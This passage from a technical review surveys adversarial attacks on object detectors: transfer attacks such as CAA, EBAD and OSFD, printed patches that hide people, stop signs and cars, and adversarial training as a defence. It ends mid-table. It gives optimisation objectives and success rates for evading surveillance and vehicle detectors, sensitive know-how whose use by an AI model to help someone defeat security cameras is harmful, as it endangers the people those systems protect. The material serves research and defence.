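Forcing another detector to give one particular wrong label is harder than causing just any error. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes CAA, an attack that tries to make the wrong label more plausible by changing the rest of the scene. The researchers recorded how often each pair of classes appears together in a set of training images, and at what distances and sizes. Suppose an attacker wants the detector to label one of two birds in a photo as a table. Tables often appear with chairs, so CAA may also make the detector label the other bird as a chair and detect a phantom chair nearby. The paper calls these extra changes *helper objects*.

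CAA uses TOG's method on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. It starts without helpers, then adds one at a time, up to five. It submits each version of the image to the target detector and stops if the wrong label appears, so it makes at most six queries. It needs only the labels and boxes that the detector returns.

On PASCAL VOC images at ε = 10, CAA caused six target detectors to output the chosen label on an average of 29% of images, compared with 18% for an attack without helpers. The rate was 27% when the helpers had random labels and positions, so realistic context contributed little of the gain. Some of the rest may come from having several attempts at each image.

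EBAD also combines surrogates, but addresses a different problem. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's in targeted attacks. An attack on the plain sum of the two losses therefore mostly fools YOLOv3. EBAD multiplies each surrogate's loss Lᵢ by a weight

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

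where N is the number of surrogates. For losses of 60 and 1, the weights are 61/120 ≈ 0.51 and 61/2 = 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the sum. EBAD then submits the resulting image to the target detector, raises or lowers one weight, recomputes the image and keeps whichever weight gives the lowest loss on the target. It repeats this for each weight in turn.

The table shows how often the chosen label appeared at ε = 10, with at most five queries per image. The four convolutional targets are RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox and FreeAnchor:

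| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Four convolutional targets, average | DETR (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of losses | 28% | 92% | 11% | 6% |
| Balanced weights, no queries | 71% | 86% | 32% | 12% |
| Weights adjusted by queries, not balanced | 61% | 99% | 26% | 15% |
| EBAD (both) | 86% | 97% | 54% | 29% |
| CAA | 56% | 76% | 29% | 20% |

Balancing alone roughly doubles or triples the success rate without any access to the target. The queries add almost as much again, but they require the target's loss value, which a service that returns only boxes and labels does not provide. Winter and colleagues therefore classify EBAD as a grey-box attack.

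### Distorting the backbone's features

OSFD, the attack that Ding and colleagues propose, ignores the surrogate's boxes and labels. Detection heads vary widely, but many detectors use the same or similar backbones, so OSFD attacks the features that the backbone computes. It maximises

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²

where Fᵢⱼ is feature j at stage i of the backbone, Nᵢ is the number of features at that stage and k is 3. T is a random transformation that rotates the image by up to 7 degrees or enlarges it by up to 10%, and then blurs it.

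The factor k makes the attack suppress strong features. Suppose k is 3 and a feature on a pedestrian has a value of 2 in the clean image. The loss compares the feature's value in the attacked image with 3 × 2 = 6, so the squared difference starts at (2 − 6)² = 16. Lowering the feature to 1 increases the squared difference to 25, while raising it to 3 reduces it to 9. The attack tries to increase the loss, so it lowers the feature.

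Beside the pedestrian, OSFD strengthens features instead of weakening them. The random rotation can move a moderately active feature, say 0.5, to a place where the clean image had a value of 0, so raising the feature increases the squared difference. Together, the weaker object and stronger surroundings can remove the correct box and add false ones nearby.

With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and ε = 5, OSFD reduced the average mAP of seven other detectors to 3.9, compared with 13.0 for TOG with momentum and input diversity. Without OSFD's random transformations, the average rose to 19.5, because the loss then suppresses features everywhere and cannot strengthen those around the object.

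### Seven detectors in one benchmark

The designers of these attacks used different images, budgets and definitions of success. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues compared them on the same seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007. The table gives the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. A dagger marks results where the attack was computed on that detector:

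| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0† |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 95.7† | 89.8 | 17.2 |
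| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4† | 10.9 |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

Swin-T and Swin-L are small and large versions of Swin, a transformer used as a backbone. Under the OSFD attack computed on YOLOv3, five of the other detectors lost 84% to 93% of their mAP, but DINO lost only 27%. DINO lost less than 5% under each of the other attacks.

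Winter and colleagues also split the damage into localisation and classification errors, but that breakdown lists identical figures for FCOS and Mask R-CNN, probably because of a misprint, so the mAP figures are safer to use.

The benchmark puts CAA and EBAD at a disadvantage because mAP counts all errors, and these two attacks aim for specific wrong labels, whereas OSFD benefits from any error. EBAD is also designed to query the detector it attacks, but Winter and colleagues let it query only its own surrogates. The 4.5% loss on DINO therefore measures how well EBAD transfers without the queries that had improved its results on DETR from 12% to 29%. It is unknown whether a few queries to DINO would help as much.

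All three attacks are too slow to alter live video, though an attacker could use them to prepare a photograph in advance. On a high-end graphics card from 2018, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD took 44 and CAA took 84.

### Equal ε, unequal visibility

The attacks in the table above are not equally visible, even where ε is the same. EBAD's ε limits the total change to any pixel value, while CAA's limits only the change per step. At ε = 10, CAA's largest change averaged 43.5 levels.

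Winter and colleagues therefore also measured visibility with LPIPS. This score passes the clean and attacked images through a network trained for image classification and measures how far apart its internal features are. Tests with human viewers have shown that such scores match people's judgements better than pixel differences do. From their own inspection, Winter and colleagues estimate that changes below about 0.2 are hard to see and that those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. These are the averages:

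| Attack | Setting ε | Largest pixel change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 (ℓ2) | 90 | 0.23 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 0.40 |

At ε = 30, EBAD is more visible than CAA, although its largest pixel change is about half as big. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, not how many pixels changed, and the ℓ2 norm followed LPIPS more closely. Visibility varies between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for CAA at ε = 30, so an average can hide some images where the perturbation is obvious.

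Winter and colleagues consider OSFD the clearest example of the ℓ∞ norm's weakness, because it has the smallest pixel change in the table but a higher LPIPS score than EBAD at ε = 10. The comparison is not entirely fair because OSFD resizes the image, and the researchers resized it back before computing LPIPS and the ℓ2 norm.

This resizing must account for part of the reported ℓ2 norm, which averages about 8,260. PASCAL VOC images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they contain at most 750,000 values. If no value changes by more than 7, the norm cannot exceed 7 × √750,000 ≈ 6,060. The resizing probably raises the LPIPS score too.

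The ranking of the attacks on DINO does not depend on this problem. CAA and EBAD at ε = 30 visibly damaged the images but reduced DINO's performance by less than 5%, while OSFD reduced it more with a lower LPIPS score.

### A different implementation or image size

Transfer can fail even between two versions of the same detector. Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's code, then tested them on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software toolbox. These are the mAP scores:

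| Attack | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Untargeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Vanishing | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Fabrication | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Most likely wrong label | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Least likely label | 16.4 | 69.7 |

The two versions share a design but differ in their code and probably in their learned weights, so knowing that a camera runs YOLOv3 would not be enough for this attack. It might be enough for a better attack such as OSFD, which transferred well to detectors with quite different designs when computed on YOLOv3.

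Resizing the attacked image removed most of the effect of AFOG, an attack that Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. AFOG computes its perturbation on a resized copy of the image. When Winter and colleagues tested it on DETR with ε = 30, mAP fell from 80.3 on clean images to 13.2 on the attacked copies, but was 66.6 after they resized the copies to the photos' original dimensions.

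Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so if one pixel is 8 levels too bright and the next is 8 levels too dark, averaging them cancels both changes. An attacker who can supply images only at their original size would lose most of AFOG's effect, even with full knowledge of DETR. They could probably recover some of it by including the resizing in the gradient computation, but the published attack does not do this.

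### Is DINO robust because it is a transformer?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors. Their results support this for DINO, but not for transformers in general. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost about 90% under all three versions of OSFD, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 86% to the version computed on YOLOv3.

DINO itself fails when the attacker has its gradients. In tests on COCO at ε = 8 with ten steps, AFOG lowered the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 1.4 with the same settings, while random noise of the same strength left it at 56.2. A transformer detector's encoder has attention weights that set how much information each image position takes from others. The *Corrupting Attention* attack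 uses PGD to push these weights towards a wrong pattern at the positions of objects. One such pattern gives every position equal weight, and another reverses their order.

Using a larger model did not protect the detector either. DINO with an EVA backbone has over a billion parameters, and its mAP fell from 62.1 to 11.6 under attack.

All six attack columns in the benchmark table are transfer tests for DINO, because none of the attacks used it as a surrogate. DINO lost little accuracy, which shows that it is hard to fool with attacks built on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or the small Swin-T Mask R-CNN. Jayasundara and colleagues list five older transfer attacks that did no better, leaving DINO with 42 to 51 of its 56.8 mAP despite having twice the usual budget.

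The similarity of the backbones explains more of the results than the distinction between transformers and convolutional networks. Ding and colleagues computed perturbations on VFNet, a convolutional one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, and tested them on seven others. The table gives the mAP on COCO's stricter scale:

| Target | Backbone | Clean | TOG with momentum and input diversity | OSFD |
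|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 52.1 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 65.6 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 40.5 | 11.9 |

The three detectors with the same backbone as VFNet had the lowest scores, followed by Faster R-CNN with a deeper version of that backbone. DETR's transformer layers gave it no visible protection. Developers often start from the same published ImageNet weights, so detectors with the same type of backbone may also share much of the backbone's training.

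Li and colleagues found the same pattern among adversarially trained detectors. They combined three detection heads (Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR) with two backbones and tested the perturbations made for each detector on the others. Attacks transferred more easily between detectors with different heads on the same backbone than between detectors with different backbones. The backbone's size does not fully explain this, since DN-DETR's backbone has about 23 million parameters and the rest of the detector has about 20 million.

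DINO's results fit this explanation. Its backbone is Swin-L, and the most damaging perturbation came from the Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, the surrogate with the most similar backbone. In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer between DETR and a version of DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones. Their attack lowered DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.2 (a 75% loss) when computed on DETR, and DETR's from 42.1 to 12.4 (a 71% loss) when computed on DINO. AFOG transferred less well, leaving DINO at 17.8 and DETR at 13.2.

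These two detectors share a ResNet-50 backbone and a transformer design, so the test cannot separate their effects. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to attention, but their perturbation passes through the backbone before reaching the attention layers. They cite a 2026 study by Nazeri and colleagues in which attacks transferred readily between DETR variants but much less to Faster R-CNN. This suggests the parts of the detector other than the backbone matter too.

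To separate them, someone would have to compute OSFD on a different type of detector with a Swin-L backbone and try it on DINO. A large loss would show that DINO resisted attacks in the benchmark mainly because the surrogates were too different from it. Winter and colleagues attribute the lack of attacks computed on modern detectors largely to software. The code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD relies on older versions of toolboxes such as MMDetection, which do not include DINO.

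## How do printed patches and patterns fool detectors?

An attacker who cannot edit the image file can still change what the camera films, for example by wearing a printed shirt or putting stickers on a road sign. An *adversarial patch* is a visible pattern, confined to one region, that misleads a model. No pixel budget ε applies, so each colour can be as strong as the printer allows. But the attacker no longer controls the rest of the picture, and the pattern has to keep working when distance, viewing angle, light, folds in the cloth and the camera change how it looks.

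In laboratory tests, printed patterns have hidden people, road signs and a model car from detectors. The printed versions usually work less well than the same patterns pasted digitally into images, and their success rate depends heavily on the detector and the setting.

### Averaging over random views

An ordinary adversarial example often stops working after a small rotation or a change in brightness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) solved this with *expectation over transformation*, which optimises the attacker's average loss over many random views instead of the loss on a single image. Suppose pattern A lowers a detector's "person" score to 0.05 from the front but only to 0.80 from the side, while pattern B lowers it to 0.20 and 0.25. A's average score is 0.425 and B's is 0.225, so optimising the average favours B, even though A works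 better from the front.

The attack samples new random views at every step and computes the gradient through them, back to the pattern. This is possible even for a pattern on a three-dimensional object because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is roughly a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels, plus a constant.

The 2017 tests used a classifier, which labelled a 3D-printed turtle with a computed surface pattern as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10. The researchers found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, which helps explain why printed patterns are so conspicuous.

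For a patch P that hides objects from a detector, the general problem is

minimise over P: E[ S(A(P, x, t)) ] + β · R(P) + γ · C(P)

Here x is a random scene, t is a random transformation, and A pastes the transformed patch into the scene. E is the average over scenes and transformations. Since the scenes show many different people, the result is a universal pattern.

S is the detection score, which has to cover every candidate box around the object, as in other vanishing attacks. One option is to use the highest score of any candidate, so that the attack always lowers whichever box currently scores highest. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) instead adds up (s + 1)² over all candidates with a score s above −1. A positive s means that the detector considers the box occupied. A candidate at 2 adds 9 to the sum, one at 0 adds 1 and one at −3 adds nothing, so the attack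 does not try to lower scores that are already well below the cut-off.

R is a roughness penalty called *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has seven jumps, so its roughness is 7. A row of four black pixels followed by four white ones has one jump and a roughness of 1. When the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels covers two patch pixels, the alternating row blurs into uniform grey, while the second row keeps its edge. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested patterns on road signs and found that this penalty increased the distance at which the patterns worked.

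C penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each pixel, it measures the distance to the nearest printable colour. If the strongest printable green has a value of 200, a pixel with a green of 240 adds 40 to C. The weights β and γ balance smoothness and printability against fooling the detector, since a perfectly smooth and printable pattern might not fool it. Some attacks leave C out, and Athalye and colleagues instead included random colour errors among the transformations.

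### Stop signs

The first physical attacks on road signs fooled classifiers but not detectors. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on another group's photographs and videos of altered stop signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The original classifier had been given closely cropped signs resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector places its own boxes, rarely exactly, so the position and scale of the pattern vary within the box. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector, but they did not rule out that one could exist.

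The group behind the altered signs produced one within about two months. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, described stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was three or four feet away. Their earlier detector patterns had failed when the sign moved within the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the computation. The 2018 paper gives the number of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. The researchers computed the patterns on YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure transfer:

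| Pattern and place | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 189 of 220 (86%) |
| Poster over the whole sign, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
| Two stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

These percentages are less precise than the frame counts suggest, because each test used several seconds of video in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unaltered sign, which a detector may also miss when the sign is far away or partly out of view. They point out that a real vehicle would rely on most of its frames rather than a few. Under a simple majority rule, YOLOv2 would miss the sign in all four tests, but Faster R-CNN would still find it in both outdoor tests.

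The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was out of frame. The attack also failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, because the camera recorded the sign's shape and lettering but lost the details of the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that YOLOv2 detected as stop signs when placed on a wall or cupboard, but these worked in 25% to 79% of frames.

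Faster R-CNN is also vulnerable when the attacker has access to its gradients. For *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed complete signs, changing only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering. In indoor photographs from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, their strongest "person" pattern made the detector label the sign as a person 87% of the time.

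### Patches that do not touch the object

A patch can also disrupt the detection of objects it doesn't cover. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) first tried a well-known patch that made classifiers output "toaster", and found that Faster R-CNN still recognised everything in the scene. Their own patch, a 40-by-40-pixel square in the corner of the image, attacks bounding boxes and class labels together. It lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 75.1 to 2.9. They report that YOLO's mAP fell from 65.7 to 0, although the scores they list for the 20 classes average 3.4.

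DPatch has no physical result to compare with these figures. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) noticed that its digital result relied on impossible colours, because the method never restricts pixel values to the valid range. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with COCO images, where the clean AP50 was 55.4. DPatch lowered AP50 to 9.2 without the restriction, but only to 39.6 with valid colours and random positions, sizes and rotations, which was only slightly lower than with a random image.

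Lee and Kolter attribute this to DPatch's objective, which rewards the detector for finding the patch even if it still finds everything else. Their alternative maximises the detector's loss on the real objects and lowered AP50 to 13.8 under the same conditions. They printed this patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it suppressed detections of other objects in view. It had less influence on distant objects and failed on those detected with high confidence. They reported no counts for this demonstration, so the patch's physical success rate is unknown.

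### Hiding people

People are a harder target than stop signs because they differ in clothing, size and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch for a piece of cardboard about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of their body. They pasted it onto photographs of pedestrians and measured how many YOLOv2 still detected:

| Patch | People still detected |
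|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 78% |
| Computed to lower both scores | 39% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26% |

The figure for clean images is 100% by definition because the researchers used the detector's own output on those images as the correct answer. Covering part of the body accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop, and the best pattern accounts for about 61 more. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector change "person" to another class. One patch that lowered both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one.

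Thys and colleagues' physical evidence is video of people holding the printed patch, again without counts. They report that the patch worked well if held in the right position, but that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Wu and colleagues supplied the missing measurements. They first pasted patches onto people in COCO images, with these AP scores for "person":

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
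|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The grey patch alone caused about half of the performance loss that the YOLOv2 patch caused in Faster R-CNN, so a patch result without such a control can greatly overstate the pattern's effect. The patch computed on YOLOv2 also transferred well, reducing Faster R-CNN's performance slightly more than the patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself.

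Much of this transfer disappeared when the patterns were printed on posters. The researchers took 630 photographs of people with and without posters at 15 locations. The Faster R-CNN model that had lost 61 points in the digital test deteriorated only slightly with the printed posters. Holding the YOLOv2 poster upside down made it much less effective, which confirms that the detector responds to the particular pattern and not just to busy texture.

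To find out why the attack weakens when printed, Wu and colleagues laid small paper patches on printed photographs of people and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters did. The patches were accurate prints on flat paper, so the researchers attribute the weakening mainly to the camera, whose pixels, processing and compression alter the pattern.

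They then printed eight designs on clothing and took 360 photographs at ten locations, including 40 of ordinary clothes. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. With 40 photographs per design, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus 15 percentage points. At that rate, the chance of staying hidden for ten video frames in a row would be about one in a thousand if each frame were an independent trial. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real chance is higher, but a system that raises an alarm after a single detection would still be hard to evade.

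Wu and colleagues found that simulating folds in the cloth while computing the patch made it weaker, even in digital tests. They suspect that the extra distortions made the optimisation too difficult. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports better results for clothing designed with wrinkles, body curvature and viewing angle in mind. Its success rate against YOLOv2 was 87% in digital tests and, at best, 100% in static physical tests and 77% in dynamic ones. The static rate is higher than the digital one, which suggests that the physical scenes were easier.

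### Patches computed against hardened detectors

A defender can train a detector on images that contain a known patch, and an attacker can then compute a new patch against the retrained detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this cycle several times with YOLOv10b. A first-order patch targets the ordinary detector, a second-order patch targets the detector trained against first-order patches, and so on up to the sixth order. They ran four versions of the experiment, in which each round added either one patch or three, and the detector trained on either the newest patches alone or all patches so far.

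The ordinary detector's AP for "person" on COCO was 59 on clean images and 52 with plain grey squares in place of the patches. In the simplest version, which used one new patch per round and no older ones, the patches lowered AP by a further 10 points on average and 16 at most. The effect on a person with a patch must be larger, because only about half of the people in the test images had one. Higher-order patches lowered AP more on average than first-order patches, and training restored only part of the lost accuracy.

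The researchers also tried the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. When the hardened detectors had trained on all earlier patches, later-order patches also tended to do more damage to these 21, though unevenly from round to round. When the hardened detectors had trained only on the newest patches, the second-order patches were clearly stronger than the first-order ones, but patches from later rounds lost some of this gain. An attacker may therefore benefit from developing patches against a defended detector even if the target has no defence.

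Bayer and colleagues ran no physical trials. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute, which limited the number of rounds, and they could not tell whether either side would eventually win.

### One surface pattern for several detectors

In May 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues addressed the weak transfer of printed patterns in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They computed a pattern for the whole surface of a car, using a driving simulator to vary distance, angle and light. They chose four surrogates whose gradients differed most from one another: YOLOv3, ViTDet and two versions of Mask R-CNN, with ConvNeXt and Swin-T backbones.

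The gradients from such different surrogates can conflict. For example, if the gradients for two detectors on a small part of the car door are (10, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), their sum is (9.4, 0.8). A step in that direction improves the attack on the first detector but weakens the attack on the second. The method replaces the two gradients with the nearest pair that are perpendicular and equally long, roughly (1.00, 0.06) and (−0.06, 1.00). A step along their sum, (0.94, 1.06), improves the attack on both. The method does this separately for each small area of the surface, because the gradients may conflict on the door but not on the roof.

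For the physical test, the researchers covered a 1:18 scale model car with printed film. The table gives the share of images in which the detector's confidence in the correct class fell below 50%:

| Detectors | Simulator | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformer-based detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The loss of 9 to 11 points between the simulator and the toy-sized car is small compared with the loss for Wu and colleagues' posters on Faster R-CNN, and the pattern works on detectors that were not used to design it. However, the study does not state how many physical photographs it used, and a toy-sized car is only a partial substitute for a real one. It also defines success generously, since a system with a lower cut-off would still report a car at 40% confidence.

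Simulator tests give some idea of which parts of the method matter. Removing the roughness penalty lowered success by 13 to 14 points in all three groups. Patterns computed on a single detector did poorly against very different ones. Patterns computed on two similar surrogates, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred much less well than those computed on two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth surrogate to the chosen four brought almost no improvement.

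### What the attacker must know and control

Printed patches and attacks that make small pixel changes both need gradients, from the target detector or a similar surrogate model. They differ mainly in that the attacker must then alter the digital image the detector receives for a pixel attack, but only has to place a printed patch in the camera's view.

Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used TOG to compute a single faint pattern, with ε = 8, that hides vehicles from a YOLOv3 detector. When they computed it on vehicles 1,500 metres away and applied it at other distances, the median loss of mAP was over 95%. The attacker needs the full model to compute the pattern, and might get it through an insider or stolen hardware. Applying the pattern doesn't require the model, but the attacker must get into the camera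 or its image stream unnoticed. Van Lier and colleagues consider this unlikely to succeed against a well-secured military system.

An attacker using a patch needs only an object that the camera will film, not access to the image stream. Without that access, they cannot adjust the pattern for each frame, so they must choose one design before knowing the exact light, distance and angle. A patch is also easier to see than a faint perturbation, so a guard may notice it, and software can try to find and remove it.

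## Does adversarial training protect detectors?

Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, partly protects detectors. It is the most widely accepted defence for image classifiers, and several groups have adapted it to detectors. With the best recipe that Li and colleagues found, Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 32.2 on PASCAL VOC under an attack that reduces the ordinary version to 0.1. The same training lowers its AP50 on clean images from 80.4 to 69.7. Several higher figures in the literature were measured under weaker attacks.

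### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage to each image as the budget allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

E is the average over the training images. For a detector, L is the sum of the class and box loss terms over all the objects in the image. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it with FGSM or PGD. For each batch, it attacks the images using the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

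In the earlier linear example, with 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, a perturbation of 0.02 per pixel lowered the score by 2. The same perturbation lowers a score that uses 100 pixels with weights of size 0.1 by only 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, although the two sets of weights have the same Euclidean length. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong cues over many weak ones. The weak cues also help with clean images, so some loss of accuracy on those images is expected.

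### What MTD, CWAT and RobustDet changed

The earliest of the three methods, MTD, dates from 2019. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang found that an attack on the class term of the loss also damages the box positions, and vice versa, because both depend on the same backbone. But the gradients of the two terms differ in size and often in direction, so they can interfere when added together. MTD therefore takes one FGSM step on each term separately, computes the full loss for both resulting images, and trains on the image with the higher loss.

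CWAT corrects an imbalance between classes. In a street scene with nine pedestrians and one dog, the dog accounts for roughly a tenth of the average loss, so it has little effect on the attack. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) averages the loss within each class and then across classes, so the dog counts for half. It also caps the loss of each object, because an object that the detector already gets badly wrong could otherwise dominate the sum and keep the attack concentrated on it instead of on the others.

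RobustDet, discussed earlier under the name AARD, was an attempt to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, took a detector trained with MTD and trained it for a few more steps on clean images. Its loss on most attacked images rose. Training on attacked images likewise raised the loss on most clean ones. They concluded that the two kinds of image compete for the same weights, and gave the detector several sets of convolution filters, θ₁ to θ_M. A discriminator examines each image and outputs M proportions that add up to 1, and the detector uses the blend

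π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + … + π_Mθ_M

so that clean and attacked images pass through different filters. Besides the 41.5 under attack, Dong and colleagues reported an AP50 of 75.4 on clean images, compared with 77.5 for an ordinary SSD. If correct, this would have been a large gain in robustness for about two points of clean accuracy.

### The same methods under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues tested all three methods on PASCAL VOC with 20-step PGD at ε = 8. They tried four step sizes and used 2, a quarter of the budget, because it did the most damage. They also trained detectors by plain adversarial training, which attacks the ordinary detection loss. The table gives AP50:

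| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, class attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, class attack | Faster R-CNN, box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | not run | not run | not run |

MTD and CWAT did no better than plain adversarial training. The differences under attack were about one point, in both directions. All three gave real protection, but they lowered clean AP50 by about 20 points.

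RobustDet kept its clean accuracy, but its apparent robustness vanished with the smaller steps. Dong and colleagues had not found this problem when they varied the number of PGD steps from 5 to 20. The robustness probably vanished because the discriminator treats an image attacked in small steps as clean and selects the filters for clean images, which are no more robust than an ordinary detector's.

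Even the remaining scores are upper limits. Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, because it is slow on detectors and parts of it work only on classifiers. A stronger attack might lower the score of about 20 further.

### A backbone that is already robust

All these detectors started from a backbone trained on clean ImageNet images and were trained on adversarial examples only during detection training. Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the VOC training set has 16,551 images, compared with over a million in ImageNet. Li and colleagues therefore took a ResNet-50 backbone that another group had adversarially trained on ImageNet, built a detector on it and adversarially trained the whole detector on VOC. They set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the other parts so that the backbone would change slowly.

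With this recipe and plain adversarial training, Faster R-CNN's AP50 rose from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. MTD and CWAT improved by similar amounts and still had no clear advantage over the plain method. SSD gained less, rising from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to its smaller input images.

Variations on the recipe show where the gain comes from. These are the results for Faster R-CNN, all with the same optimiser:

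| Starting backbone | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarially trained | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
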